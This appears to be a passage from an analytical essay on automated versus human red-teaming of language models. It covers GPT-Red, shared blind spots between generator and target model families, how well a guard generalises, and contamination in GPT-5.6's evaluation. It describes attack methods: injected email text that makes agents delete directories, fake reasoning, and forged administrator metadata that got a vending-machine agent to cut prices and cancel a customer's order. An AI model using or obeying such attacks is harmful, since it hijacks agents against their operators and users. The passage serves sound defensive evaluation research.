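GPT-Red's design gives a reason to expect this. Before each training attempt, the system chooses a goal, such as making an agent delete a directory, and a place for the attack text, such as an email. GPT-Red then searches for text that achieves the goal from that position. It doesn't have to notice other parts of the product that are open to attack, or easily caused harms that are missing from the list of goals. A human tester can notice both. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise consider manual red teaming critical for finding new kinds of attack, even as automated methods become more common.

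There are few examples of attacks that people found and an automated search tried but failed to find. One candidate is the simulated control panel from the prompt-injection competition, which worked far better than fictional framing in general. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a generator told to use fiction would also find it.

In another case, people and a model found the same weakness. GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as a conclusion it has already reached. According to Wallace and colleagues, the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, although other researchers discovered it independently. Fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy among the many human entrants in the competition.

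GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a working product after practising on a simulated version. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack on the real machine used invented metadata to make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. This is a familiar trick, and people had again supplied the three goals.

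So it makes sense for human testers to look for new mechanisms and overlooked parts of a product, and for a generator to then write many versions of what they find. Anthropic, as quoted by Chouldechova and colleagues, similarly describes red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation.

### Generators and targets from one family

Many developers will use one of their own models to test another. The two may share blind spots, so the generator may miss weaknesses in the target. Both probably learned from much the same text, and similar safety training may have taught them the same known attacks. But a related model might also write prompts that work unusually well on the target, because the two respond to language in similar ways. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

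*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) by default uses an attacker and a target from the same model family, with Qwen3.5-9B attacking Qwen3-4B. It reasons that an organisation usually has information about the model it is testing and can choose a generator to match. Developers can do this, but that doesn't show that a matching generator finds more failures. The generator is also newer and more than twice the size of the target, so a high success rate could come from its greater ability rather than the shared family.

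A cleaner test keeps the target fixed and swaps the generator. The same paper does this with Gemma-3-12B as the target and either Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma-3-12B as the generator. These generators differ in age and size as well as family, so it is hard to attribute a difference in success to family alone. Researchers could get a better answer from a large grid of pairs, like the one in the capability-gap experiment, by comparing pairs within a family to pairs across families at the same capability gap.

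GPT-Red, which began as GPT-5.5, found working attacks on GPT-5.5 and all the earlier GPT-5 models, so a generator can find at least some weaknesses in closely related models. But GPT-Red could query its targets and learn from the results, and this feedback may have revealed weaknesses it wouldn't have predicted. The agents that diagnosed their own failures well also had feedback, since they could use the record of the failed attempt. Neither result shows what a generator would miss when it writes prompts without feedback, or what a model from another company would have found.

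A test of a defence gives the clearest sign that different model families write different attacks. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used attacks written by two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, to train a guard, which is a model that detects attacks on agents connected to business software. The researchers then had models from other companies write new attacks.

| Who wrote the attacks | Attacks tested | Attacks the guard caught | 95% interval |
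|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Sonnet | 133 | 99.2% | 97.7% to 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 85.5% | 81.4% to 89.6% |

The guard missed one attack from the familiar writers and 39 from GPT-5.4-mini. It still caught 85% to 90% of attacks from unfamiliar families, so it did learn something general, but a drop of nearly 14 points suggests that it also relied on features particular to the Anthropic models' attacks. The two rows may cover different scenarios, which could account for some of the drop. Even so, *AgentRedBench* seems to go too far in concluding that the guard responds to an attack's content and not to its author's style. A guard that looks nearly perfect against the generator whose attacks it was trained on could let through one attack in seven from another.

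The same issue arises for a target model in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red both wrote attacks for the model's safety training and later took part in testing it. In a test modelled on the prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. A low success rate was likely if GPT-5.6 had learned to recognise this particular attacker.

Wallace and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping some material out of training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also reserved some datasets, and all agentic coding, for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in its best test and considerably fewer in its worst, though still more than half. So it learned to resist many of the attacks it hadn't seen. But GPT-Red also wrote many of the test attacks, so they are only partly independent of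 the training.

They also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition. The automatic grader counted one success against GPT-5.6, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong. These attacks didn't come from OpenAI's models, but people had written them for older targets, and nobody revised them after GPT-5.6 resisted. A low ASR against skilled testers attacking GPT-5.6 directly, or against another company's generator given the same number of queries, would be much stronger evidence that the model's resistance isn't specific to GPT-Red.
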